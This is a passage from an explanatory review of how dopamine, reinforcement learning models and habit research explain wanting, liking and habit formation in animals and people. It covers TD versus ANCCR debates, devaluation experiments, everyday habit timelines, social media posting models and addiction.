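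Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the reward prediction error altogether and proposed that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In TD learning, an animal learns how much reward to expect after a cue. In their model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for cues that preceded the reward more often than chance would predict. Suppose a bell rings 100 times a day and food arrives five times, always just after a bell. The bell is a poor predictor of food, which follows it only 5 per cent of the time, but it is a good candidate for the cause of the food because it preceded every meal.

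The two theories predict nearly the same signals in most experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests in mice for which the predictions differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The TD error should have been largest for the first drops and then declined slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

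In another test, the experimenters lengthened the wait between a cue and the sugar from three seconds to nine. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue did not shrink significantly, as it should have if later rewards count for less. In a third test, mice learned that one cue led to a second and the second to sugar, while the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Every mouse learned, although a TD learner should have failed because the error that passes value back to the first cue was missing.

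Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some version of TD learning might still fit their data, because theorists are free to choose how the model represents time and waiting. They see this freedom as a weakness because it makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, responded with an experiment for which the two theories again make different predictions. In every 20 trials, mice smelled odour A eight times, and water followed it six times. Another eight trials were blank. The experimenters then added water to six of the blank trials. For some mice this extra water came without warning, while for others a new odour, C, came before it.

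Odour A had preceded every reward, but in both groups it now preceded only six of the 12. A mouse that reasons only from rewards back to their causes should lose confidence in odour A equally in both groups. But only the mice that received the extra water without warning licked less at odour A. The dopamine response to odour A also fell sharply in the eight recorded mice from that group, and much less in the five mice that had odour C.

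TD learning can explain this through the value of waiting. Suppose odour A has a value of 0.75 and waiting has a value of 0.1, so the odour produces an error of about 0.65. If water may arrive at any moment without an odour before it, the value of waiting might rise to 0.4, and the error would fall to 0.35. If an odour always precedes the water, a mouse that smells nothing has little reason to expect water, so the value of waiting stays low.

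This success also depends on the choice of representation. A TD model that perfectly timed every moment between trials wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues partly addressed the complaint about excessive freedom by training neural networks with TD learning and letting them form their own representations. These came to resemble the representations in the best hand-built model.

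*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a *Nature Neuroscience* commentary published alongside the study, concluded that the results reaffirm the prediction-error account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may treat odours A and C as alike because both lead to water. A familiar kind of cue would then still precede every reward, which would protect odour A. This explanation came after the result, but it can be tested, because the protection should weaken if the mice treat the two cues as very different.

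*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a paper by ANCCR's supporters, reports that mice learn from each experience in proportion to the time between rewards, which simple trial-by-trial models don't predict. If rewards come ten times further apart, a mouse learns about ten times as much from each, so it learns about the same amount in an hour of training. A third theory, proposed by Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, holds that learning depends on how much a cue reduces an animal's uncertainty about when the reward will come.

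In May 2026 Dudhabhate and Costa described the field as "ablaze with ardent debate" and expected researchers either to improve the TD framework greatly or to abandon it. Costa has a position in the debate, having also led the study of neutral cues. Both sides accept the original recordings, which ANCCR can also reproduce, but they disagree about the calculation behind them. There is good evidence that a brain and a trained program learn from similar signals, but the stronger claim that the brain runs the TD algorithm is unresolved.

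### Wanting without liking

The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. *From Reward to Anhedonia* reports that rats pressed up to 2,000 times an hour, for hours, until exhausted, and lost interest in food and sleep. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* notes that researchers later found that blocking dopamine could disrupt this self-stimulation.

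TD learning may explain why the behaviour is so extreme. The stored value of a lever that delivers food levels off because the error shrinks as the animal comes to expect the food. If the current instead forces an error of 1 every time, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises by 0.5 each time and never levels off. But an electrode excites many kinds of fibre at once, so this explanation needs evidence about dopamine neurons in particular. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever to stimulate only these neurons with light, and some of them kept pressing even when each press also shocked their feet. However, Shizgal (2018) reports findings from both electrical and light stimulation that are hard to reconcile with the theory that dopamine drives learning through prediction errors.

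The rats' pressing shows only that they worked for more current, though for a long time many people took it as a sign of intense pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson tested the link between dopamine and pleasure in a study published in 1998. They used a poison to remove up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from rats' striatum. Such rats don't seek food and will starve beside it unless fed through a tube. Yet when sugar water ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do, and they gaped at bitter quinine. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste, and began to gape at it once illness had followed it.

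These rats reacted to sweetness as if they liked it but did nothing to get it. Experiments that raise dopamine answer the objection that the rats were too disabled to move towards food. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues reported that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran more eagerly to a sweet reward but showed no more "liking" reactions when they tasted it.

A 2000 experiment by Cindy Wyvell and Berridge makes it less likely that extra learning is the general explanation for results like the mutant mice's faster running. They trained rats before injecting amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens. When a cue for sugar appeared, the drugged rats pressed a lever far more than usual, although no sugar came and they had no chance to relearn its worth. The drug did not increase their "liking" reactions to sugar. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in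 *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, found that rats needed mesolimbic dopamine pathways to seek a reward when a cue prompted them but not to collect it.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", or incentive salience, and that "liking" depends on other systems. Many researchers still hold that dopamine's main role is in learning. The two roles are compatible, and Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, attribute both to the same brief dopamine signals. They point out that the TD algorithm doesn't specify what makes an animal respond to a cue, and that theorists have usually assumed it is the cue's learned value.

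The evidence about "liking" is also limited, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes even after surgeons have disconnected the front of the brain, so the movement could be a reflex without felt pleasure. In intact rats, however, it varies with hunger and learned aversions, as pleasure would, and drugs that act on small areas of the forebrain can strengthen it. Lip-licking is therefore a reasonable measure of how the brain evaluates a taste, but it can't establish what the rat feels.

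### Why one reward number cannot separate them

In standard RL, the reward r both measures how good an outcome was and, through learning, determines how strongly the agent pursues it. Suppose sugar gives a reward of 1 and the agent has fully learned that approaching sugar has a value of 1. To behave like Berridge and Robinson's rats, the agent would have to stop approaching sugar while r stayed at 1.

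Removing the error signal doesn't do this. With δ fixed at 0, the agent learns nothing new, but its stored value remains 1, so it keeps approaching. Lowering r would eventually stop it, but then the sugar would no longer count as good. The amphetamine experiment raises the same difficulty in the other direction, because the rats pursued sugar more even though neither their experience of it nor their reaction to it had changed.

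A programmer can add another number, as the formula for incentive salience does with κ, its factor for the body's current state. Yael Niv and colleagues proposed a different addition in 2007. In their model, the background level of dopamine represents the average rate of reward, which determines how much an agent loses by wasting time. An agent with too little dopamine would value sugar normally but have no reason to hurry. This explains sluggishness well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why a rat starves beside its food.

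Both additions let the strength of the agent's pursuit vary separately from the worth of the outcome. Neither adds anything that corresponds to pleasure, since r only changes what the agent learns. The agent has no reaction to reward equivalent to an animal licking its lips. Calling r the agent's pleasure and V its desire is therefore a choice of words, and the experiments on rats show that pleasure and desire don't rise and fall together in animals as r and V do in a fully trained agent.

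Representing reward as a single number is also a simplification. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that there may be around 100 primary reinforcers, each specified by different genes and producing its own kind of feeling. Missing out on ice cream, for example, feels different from missing out on a pleasant touch. Dudhabhate and Costa describe newer models in which different dopamine neurons track separate values. These models are based partly on the finding that some neurons respond when one reward replaces another of the same size.

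### From rodents to human desire

The error-like response of dopamine neurons appears in monkeys as well as rodents, so it probably isn't peculiar to mice. As a parallel for action prediction errors, Greenstreet and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons serving the corresponding region in monkeys fire before eye movements to the opposite side, regardless of differences in reward. Associations stored in that region last more than 100 days without reinforcement. But no one has yet shown in monkeys that this signal shrinks as an action becomes predictable, which was the crucial evidence in mice.

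The evidence that wanting is separate from liking comes mainly from experiments on rodents and tastes. In these experiments, a rat's "wanting" is an attraction to sugar or its cue that lasts for seconds or minutes, but a person can want to finish a degree for years, with no cue present and no experience of having one. Rolls argues that reasoning can give people goals that differ from those their emotions supply. An experiment that raises dopamine and counts lever presses doesn't measure such goals. Rats also can't report what they want or enjoy, so researchers have to infer both from movements. With people, researchers can also ask, though the answers may not agree with what people do.

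None of these experiments tested whether reward can turn a means into something an animal wants for its own sake. The closest result comes from one of Jeong and colleagues' tests, in which sugar stopped following a cue. The mice soon stopped licking in response to the cue, but the cue kept producing a dopamine response long afterward. If dopamine by itself amounted to wanting, the mice should still have been drawn to the cue. The experiment couldn't test this, because it recorded only licking and gave the mice no way to work for the cue.

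## Laboratory experiments on people

Experimenters can tell people, but not rats, that a reward has lost its value. But people can also guess the purpose of a test and think about how to respond, which has made human habits surprisingly hard to detect by outcome devaluation. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an early study that gave people moderate training on two actions, each of which earned a different food. After eating one food until they wanted no more of it, people worked less for that food, as moderately trained rats do.

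### Devaluation after long training

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, tested whether extra training would produce habits. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed one button for chocolates when one pattern appeared on the screen, and another button for corn chips when a different pattern appeared. A reward became available every ten seconds on average. The researchers chose this interval schedule because such schedules encourage habits in rats. One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other had 12 sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the task for three minutes without rewards.

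The 16 people with one day of training pressed less for the food they were tired of, while the 15 with three days of training pressed about as fast for either food. As training went on, the patterns also produced more activity in the three-day group's posterior putamen, a part of the striatum that researchers consider the counterpart of a region rats need for habits.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five attempts to produce habits by long training. The last two closely copied the study with chocolates and corn chips.

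| Participants | What they worked for | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Coins that counted towards a prize | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Instructions said that some coins now cost points |
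| 64 | Chocolates and corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one food |
| 51 | Chocolates and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one food |

All five attempts failed. In the shock experiment, for example, people cut their responses by 74 per cent on the disconnected side and by 2 per cent on the other, and longer training did not significantly change this difference. In the popcorn experiment, people with more training were more likely to report that they had pressed without having to remember to. Their pressing may have felt more automatic, but it was just as sensitive to what they wanted as the pressing of people with less training.

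De Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into failures to find an effect. Some pressing for the unwanted food continued in both food experiments, so participants may have formed habits that didn't strengthen in proportion to training. The researchers also reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing for a food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi and colleagues said this only on the first day. The original participants were also in a noisy scanner, which may have been stressful enough to weaken deliberate control.

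Two later teams also failed to replicate the effect of long training, even though one used a scanner. In both studies, most participants hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, even with only one day of training. The teams concluded that the task forms habits so quickly that further training adds little.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the food. A person who has eaten too much chocolate knows that nobody will make her eat more during the test, and she may want some for later. To remove this possibility, the researchers had 107 students work for pictures of gold and diamonds, both of which added to their pay. The students then read a message saying that one of the two would now reduce their pay.

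Most of the students stopped pressing for the outcome that now cost them money. A statistical analysis classified 71 of the 107 as adjusting strongly, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Of the 55 students with one day of training, 31 adjusted strongly, compared with 40 of the 52 with three days. If the task had turned pressing into a habit, longer training should not have made people more flexible.

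Before the test, the students had rated how pleasant they found each outcome. Those who still gave the costly outcome a fairly good rating tended to change their pressing less. The researchers found the same relation when they reanalysed the two earlier replications. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.32, so weak devaluation accounts for only part of the persistence. But it is a serious problem for any study that classifies people as "habitual" because they kept pressing.

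### Taking away the time to think

People may suppress a habit when a test gives them time to think. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) therefore controlled how long people had to prepare each response. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, one group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned a revised version with the keys for two of the stimuli swapped.

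In the test, people had to press a key in time with the last of four evenly spaced tones. The stimulus appeared at varying moments before that tone, leaving them anywhere from almost no time to more than a second to prepare. When time was short, the group with long practice pressed the old key more often than the other group. When people had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did not differ.

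Practice probably makes the old response come to mind quickly, and the correct one replaces it if there is time. Something similar may happen when the woman who has resolved to ignore her phone finds it in her hand before she remembers her resolution. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found the same pattern over longer intervals, in people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Extra practice biased their choices when they responded within about a second, but this bias had mostly disappeared by two and a half to three seconds.

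These results are the best laboratory evidence that repetition creates habits in people. They don't show what a habit consists of, because they fit both the stored-value account and the repetition account. The experiments also changed only which response was correct, not the value of the outcome. If the theory is right about how general habits are, making people respond quickly should also reveal habits after the outcome is devalued.

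In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all. Participants guided a character named Sam, who contacted four organisations by phone or bicycle and earned "happiness points" by meeting people or visiting the countryside. On the seventh day, 28 participants learned that two of the organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. The other 29 learned that Sam was bored with one of the two outcomes and that they should stop responding to the organisations that led to it.

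The researchers scored both groups on an index that is 0 if a person fully follows the new instructions. In the group with changed responses, the index was 0.50 when people had less than half a second to prepare, and it fell by 0.41 when they had more than 1.1 seconds. In the devaluation group, it was 0.38 with the shorter preparation time and fell by only 0.06 with the longer one. Time pressure revealed a strong tendency to make the old response in place of a new one, but only a slight tendency to respond when people should have done nothing. One reason may be that hurried people often don't respond at all, which looks like self-control when they are supposed to do nothing.

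The devaluation group's results are also hard to interpret because, over the six days of training, its score on a test of which organisation led to which outcome fell from 93 to 79 per cent. Those who remembered less tended to discriminate less between the outcomes. Someone who wrongly believes that an organisation leads to the countryside may respond to it because Sam still wants the countryside, rather than out of habit. Forgetting the outcome could also be part of how a habit develops, since a person who always makes the right response has little need to remember what it leads to. The experiment had no group that trained only briefly, so it can't show how much the six days contributed to either result.

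### What brain imaging adds

When someone presses a button for a reward they don't want, the reward's current value may play no part, or the person may have registered it but not bothered to act on it. Brain imaging might distinguish these explanations. Eder and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and scanned 41 people playing stockbrokers. The participants learned which company emblems, all geometric figures, went with which invented currencies. Separately, they learned which of three buttons earned each currency. In the first test, seeing an emblem made people favour the button for the same currency, although they had never practised pressing that button with the emblem present. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, and many have treated it as a habit-like response that does not depend on the value of the outcome.

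The experimenters then announced that one currency was worthless, and its emblem stopped drawing people to the matching button. Eder and colleagues had predicted that this would take effort, and that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with cognitive control, would become more active when the emblem appeared. Its activity fell instead, as did activity in the putamen and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks how much a person wants something. People therefore seem to have used the currency's new value directly, without having to hold back an impulse that ignored it. The result is less informative about habits that come from practice, because the experimenters deliberately never had people practice with the emblem and the button together.

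An earlier experiment from the same line of research shows that the timing of an outcome matters. After experimenters made lemonade taste bad, its cue stopped influencing people who had to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but still influenced those who would drink it later.

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) asked whether brain activity during training can predict who will later ignore a reward's loss of value. Their 199 participants, including 55 psychiatric patients, swiped left or right to earn silver or gold coins. After one kind of coin lost its value, the researchers measured the share of each person's swipes that went to the coin that was still valuable. Many people scored close to 1, meaning they had abandoned the worthless coin, and many others scored close to 0.5,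 meaning they swiped equally for both. A score of 0.648 divided the two groups.

The researchers trained a classifier on brain scans from 108 of the healthy participants and tested it on scans from people who were not in the training data. Only patterns in the left posterior putamen reliably predicted which group a person belonged to.

| People tested | Goal-directed / habitual | Performance of the classifier |
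|---|---|---|
| 108 healthy people, by cross-validation | 55 / 53 | 63 per cent correct |
| 36 other healthy people | 23 / 13 | 0.67 |
| 55 patients | 26 / 29 | 0.74 |

The figures in the last two rows are the probability that the classifier, given one randomly chosen person from each group, correctly tells which is which, so guessing would score 0.5. The scans came from before the coin lost its value, so the classifier can't have relied on the difference in swiping that it was predicting. The researchers had also removed differences in how fast people swiped during training.

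This is good evidence that the posterior putamen is involved in how people later respond to devaluation, and it fits the region's role in the study by Tricomi and colleagues. It is less certain that the people in the second group had habits. The researchers excluded anyone who, when offered both coins, did not clearly prefer the valuable one, so the remaining participants knew which coin was worthless. But they also had to know which swipe earned it, and people who knew this better were more likely to count as goal-directed. Knowing which swipe went with which signal made no significant difference, though one would expect it to matter if habits consist of such links. Everyone had a similar amount of training, so the study compares kinds of people and doesn't show practice turning a choice into a habit.

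### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, which doesn't devalue anything and instead measures how people learn from each reward. The task is like choosing between two doors. Door A leads to a blue room on 70 per cent of trials and to a red room on the other 30 per cent, and door B does the reverse. Each room has two further options, which pay out with probabilities that drift slowly over the session.

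Suppose a person takes door A, happens to reach the red room and wins money there. A simple model-free learner credits the door that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the red room's value, say to 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the blue room. Door A leads to the red room only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Door B leads there 70% of the time and is worth 0.54, so the model-based learner switches to B.

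| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Favours the same door | Favours the same door |
| Usual room, no reward | Favours the other door | Favours the other door |
| Unusual room, reward | Favours the same door | Favours the other door |
| Unusual room, no reward | Favours the other door | Favours the same door |

The 17 people in the original experiment did some of both. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was smaller if they had reached the reward through an unusual room. Signals in their ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction error, which is evidence against the brain having a separate region for each.

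Many researchers have since used the model-free part of people's choices as a measure of habit. Critics have tested this by giving the same people a devaluation test. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, found that people who were more model-based in a two-step task were better at abandoning a devalued reward. But de Wit and colleagues report that three studies that made such comparisons all found model-free scores unrelated to performance after devaluation. If model-free learning were the source of habits, people who relied on it more should have persisted more in seeking the devalued reward. The two-step task seems to measure a form of planning fairly well, but a low planning score need not mean strong habits.

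The design is another reason for doubt, because the payouts keep drifting and people have to keep changing their choices, whereas a habit develops when the same action keeps working in the same situation. Choosing a door again because it has just paid is a response to the latest reward. The earlier objection by Heinz and colleagues, that people may be choosing deliberately, also applies.

The task may not even detect model-free learning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received fuller instructions made almost entirely model-based choices. They also showed that a planner with a mistaken idea of how the task works can make choices that look partly model-free. For instance, a participant may plan carefully but wrongly believe that the position of a door on the screen matters.

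### When the goal makes the reward

In several of these experiments, students stopped pressing for a picture of gold after reading a sentence on a screen saying that gold would now lose them money. They didn't have to experience the loss first. They also had never needed repeated pairings of the picture with food or anything else to learn that it was worth having.

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022), in *Executive function assigns value to novel, goal-congruent outcomes*, tested whether people can learn from outcomes that have never been paired with reward. In one condition, participants learned from points which options were better. In another, they saw two unfamiliar abstract images before each choice, one of which was the goal for that trial, and then saw which image their choice produced. The images were new each time, so none could have become a secondary reinforcer through earlier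 pairings. People still learned which options tended to produce the goal image. Reaching it also caused reward-like responses in the brain's dopamine circuits, and activity in prefrontal regions involved in deliberate control appeared to help shape those responses.

Goals may also alter what an ordinary reward teaches. Winning $1 feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, explain this by adding a signal for success to the reward that the experimenter provides. In a simple version of their model, the agent learns from

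(1 − ω)r + ωg

where r is the payment, g is 1 if the person got the best result available in that setting and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight of the goal. Suppose payments run from 0 to 10, which the model rescales to between 0 and 1, and ω is 0.5. An option that pays 1 when its alternative pays nothing teaches the agent a value of 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55. An option that pays 2 when its alternative pays 10 has a value of only 0.1. If the experimenter later offers these two options together, the agent picks the one that pays half as much, and people in such experiments often make this kind of mistake.

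A rival explanation, which also predicts the mistake in this example but doesn't require a goal, is that people rescale each payment according to the range they have seen in that setting. The two explanations predict different choices when a setting has a third, middling option. Rescaling gives this option a middling value, but under the goal model it is not much better than the worst option, because it also fails to achieve the goal. Across seven studies, Molinaro and Collins found that their model explained people's choices as well as rescaling did, or better. The support for goals as part of the learning signal is moderate because the researchers inferred the goals from choices and did not observe them.

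The experiment with new images is harder to reconcile with a theory that starts from a fixed reward. The same kind of image was a reward or a failure depending on what the person was trying to do, so the reward function needs the current goal as an input. A defender of fixed rewards could reply that success itself reinforces people, or that the experimenter's approval does, which they have been learning to value since childhood. This would keep the reward constant, but the brain would still have to recognise an arbitrary image as a success before it could learn from it. Predicting what a person learns would therefore require knowing their goals as well as the primary reinforcers and their past pairings, as the goal-based theory of reward proposes.

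The experiment shows that people can make something reinforcing without a history of reward, but it did not turn a means into an end. The images mattered for a few seconds, as part of a task that people had agreed to do. Participants had no chance to seek out an old goal image after it had stopped counting, so the experiment did not test whether they would still want it once the reason was gone.

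### Short training and small stakes

Participants in these studies had little to lose. Those who played Sam earned £7 an hour and at most £4 more for good performance, and in the coin experiment by de Wit and colleagues the two best players won cinema vouchers. With such small rewards, a person may keep pressing out of boredom or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Rafei and colleagues suggest that a goal probably means little to people if researchers need ever more checks to make sure they keep it in mind. People also have little reason to guard against a slip that loses them a few points, so small stakes could make habits look stronger than they are when something important depends on the action.

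The length of training probably has the opposite effect. The longest of the devaluation experiments lasted about a week. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254 days across people. Most tasks also had people alternate between two buttons, and having a choice of actions can prevent habits in rats. The woman with the phone practised a single movement for months, in the same lifts and queues, for messages she cared about from the start.

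## Habits and cravings in daily life and in the clinic

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely make a reward worthless and watch what people do next, so most measure habit in other ways. Their estimates of how long a habit takes to form depend heavily on the measure they use.

### How long an everyday habit takes to form

The figure of 66 days comes from a diary study by Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), *How are habits formed*. The researchers asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy they did not yet do and to do it in the same situation every day for 12 weeks. Examples included eating fruit with lunch and running for 15 minutes before dinner. Each day the volunteers also rated on a website how far they agreed with statements such as "I do without thinking", and seven of these ratings made up an automaticity score from 0 to 42.

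For many volunteers the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Lally and colleagues described this with the curve

automaticity on day x = a − b·e^(−cx)

where a is the level of the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets the speed. They measured how long each person took to reach 95 per cent of the plateau. Suppose a score starts at 3 and approaches 30, with c at 0.04. It gains about 9 points in the first ten days but less than 1 point between days 60 and 70, and it reaches the 95 per cent mark on about day 72.

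The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 volunteers who supplied enough data. Their median time was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. The longest times are projections, because the study lasted only 84 days. Missing a single day made little difference. The study can't separate the effect of repetition from that of reward. Automaticity grew although nobody paid the volunteers for performing the action, which seems to fit Thorndike's law of exercise, but they had picked actions they wanted to do, and Lally and colleagues assumed that these were rewarding in themselves.

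*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 experiments on health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four of the experiments measured how long a habit took to form.

| Behaviour | Time to form a habit | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy eating | Median 59 days, range 4 to 335 | Only 23 per cent of participants reached the threshold |
| Eating, drinking or exercise | Median 66 days, range 18 to 254 | The study by Lally and colleagues |
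| Healthy eating and self-weighing | Mean 91 days | Participants estimated the time themselves |
| Stretching | Mean 106 days in the morning, 154 in the evening | Researchers followed participants for 90 days |

Singh and colleagues conclude that people should expect a health habit to take two to five months. This is a useful correction to the popular figure of 21 days, which comes from a self-help book, but the evidence doesn't support much more precision. The median of 59 days can only describe the minority who succeeded, and the average times for stretching are longer than the study that produced them lasted. Singh and colleagues also rated 11 of the 20 experiments as having a high risk of bias. *HabitWalk*, a later trial on physical activity, again found that people differ greatly, and that repeating the action at its cue is critical.

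Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's descriptions of their own behaviour. They may hardly notice their automatic actions, so they may have little idea how often they perform them. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, cite a study that tracked 27 people's phones for two weeks. How often people checked their phones did not correlate with their scores on a questionnaire about problem phone use. They also cite an analysis of 44 studies in which people's estimates of their media use correlated only moderately, at 0.38, with their logged use.

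Buyalskaya and colleagues worked from automatic records instead. Their main paper, *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), uses over 12 million gym visits and over 40 million opportunities for hospital staff to wash their hands. For each person, the researchers trained a program to predict the behaviour from circumstances such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. They tested it on data left out of the training and counted a habit as formed when the person's behaviour stopped becoming more predictable.

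By this measure, going to the gym took an average of about six months to become a habit, and handwashing took a few weeks, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*. One likely reason is that a nurse has many chances to wash her hands in a shift, while few people go to the gym more than once a day. The handwashing figure is less certain, because some hospital staff may already have had the habit before their badges began recording it.

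Predictable behavior isn't necessarily automatic. A man who goes to the gym every Monday because he likes the Monday class is highly predictable, but he may decide each week whether to go. Buyalskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a visit was automatic.

### Testing everyday habits by devaluation

Questionnaires and prediction programs don't show what people would do if the reward lost its value. Measures of habit can give different results, as in the popcorn experiment by de Wit and colleagues, where pressing felt more automatic after longer training but was no less sensitive to what people wanted.

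In the gym study, more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme that encouraged extra visits. The researchers consider this consistent with insensitivity to devaluation, but the evidence is indirect because the programme added a reward rather than removing one. People who already go on fixed days may also have no free evening left for extra visits. The researchers looked for insensitivity to other changes in reward that gymgoers or hospital staff might encounter, but found no evidence of it.

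David Neal and colleagues reported in 2011 that people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn there as fresh. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they were in a meeting room or had to use their non-dominant hand. Changing the place or the movement made them sensitive to the taste again, as we would expect if the habit linked a particular situation to a particular movement.

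A phone app makes a more controlled test possible. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, participants could open a game on their own phones at any hour and land a spaceship to search for gold, which was worth real money. On average, they found gold on one visit in three. After either three or ten days, the warehouse for the gold filled up, so further visits earned nothing but still had a small cost. People who had trained for ten days were less sensitive to this loss of value than those who had trained for three. Laboratory experiments have mostly failed to find this effect, perhaps partly because participants act in sessions that someone else has scheduled.

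### Posting for likes

Social media records include both people's actions and the rewards they receive. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) treated posting a picture like pressing a lever for food, with likes as the reward. They analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums devoted to men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

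Their model predicts how long a person waits between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting delays the next likes. The model weighs these costs in the way that Niv and colleagues proposed for laboratory animals. If the gap between posts is τ, the effort costs C/τ and the waiting costs R̄τ, where R̄ is the average rate of reward. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

If C is 4, a person who receives one unit of reward a day should post every two days, and a person who receives four should post every day. The agent learns the best gap between posts by using a reward prediction error to update both its estimate of R̄ and its typical gap.

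For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a fixed average rate. The gap between a user's posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when their estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was 8 to 18 per cent shorter.

A model that assumes a fixed posting rate is easy to outperform, and the correlation between likes and posting could have other causes. Someone on a trip may take better pictures, post them more often and get more likes, without the likes affecting how often she posts. A platform may also show frequent posters' pictures to more people. Lindström and colleagues found that past likes helped predict the time until the next post even after they took earlier gaps between posts into account, but this kind of analysis can't rule out a hidden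 common cause.

In one experiment, 176 people could post humorous pictures whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers set the number. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19. Likes can therefore affect how often people post, at least over a few minutes. The experiment doesn't show what kind of learning was involved, since a person who notices that her pictures are popular and decides to post more would behave the same way.

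The model also leaves out habits. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) added a habit component based on repetition, which tends to keep a person's posting rate close to its recent average regardless of likes. They compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. Models that combined reward learning with repetition fitted best, and they also did better than the model by Lindström and colleagues. People posted again slightly sooner after a post received more likes than usual, but simulated users without reward learning did not.

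More frequent posters relied more on repetition, but the relationship was weak. The researchers found no relation between habit and wellbeing. In the larger of their two samples, the typical user averaged only about one like per post, so there was little reward to learn from. The habit component may also include behavior that isn't habitual. A person who posts in her lunch break will keep a steady rate because her working hours are steady, even if she thinks carefully about each post.

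These records cover posting, but the woman with the phone mostly checks for messages. We also can't tell from them whether she has come to want messages for their own sake, because the messages still bring her news and attention from other people.

### Addiction and the limits of a simple learning model

About 70 per cent of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed each year, according to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. When people keep doing what they have resolved not to do, it looks like a habit. But people with addictions also borrow money, cross a city or find a new dealer to get a drug, and a fixed response to a situation couldn't produce such varied actions. By the test applied to Allport's banker, they want the drug. An explanation of addiction has to account for both the failure to quit and the flexible ways people get the drug.

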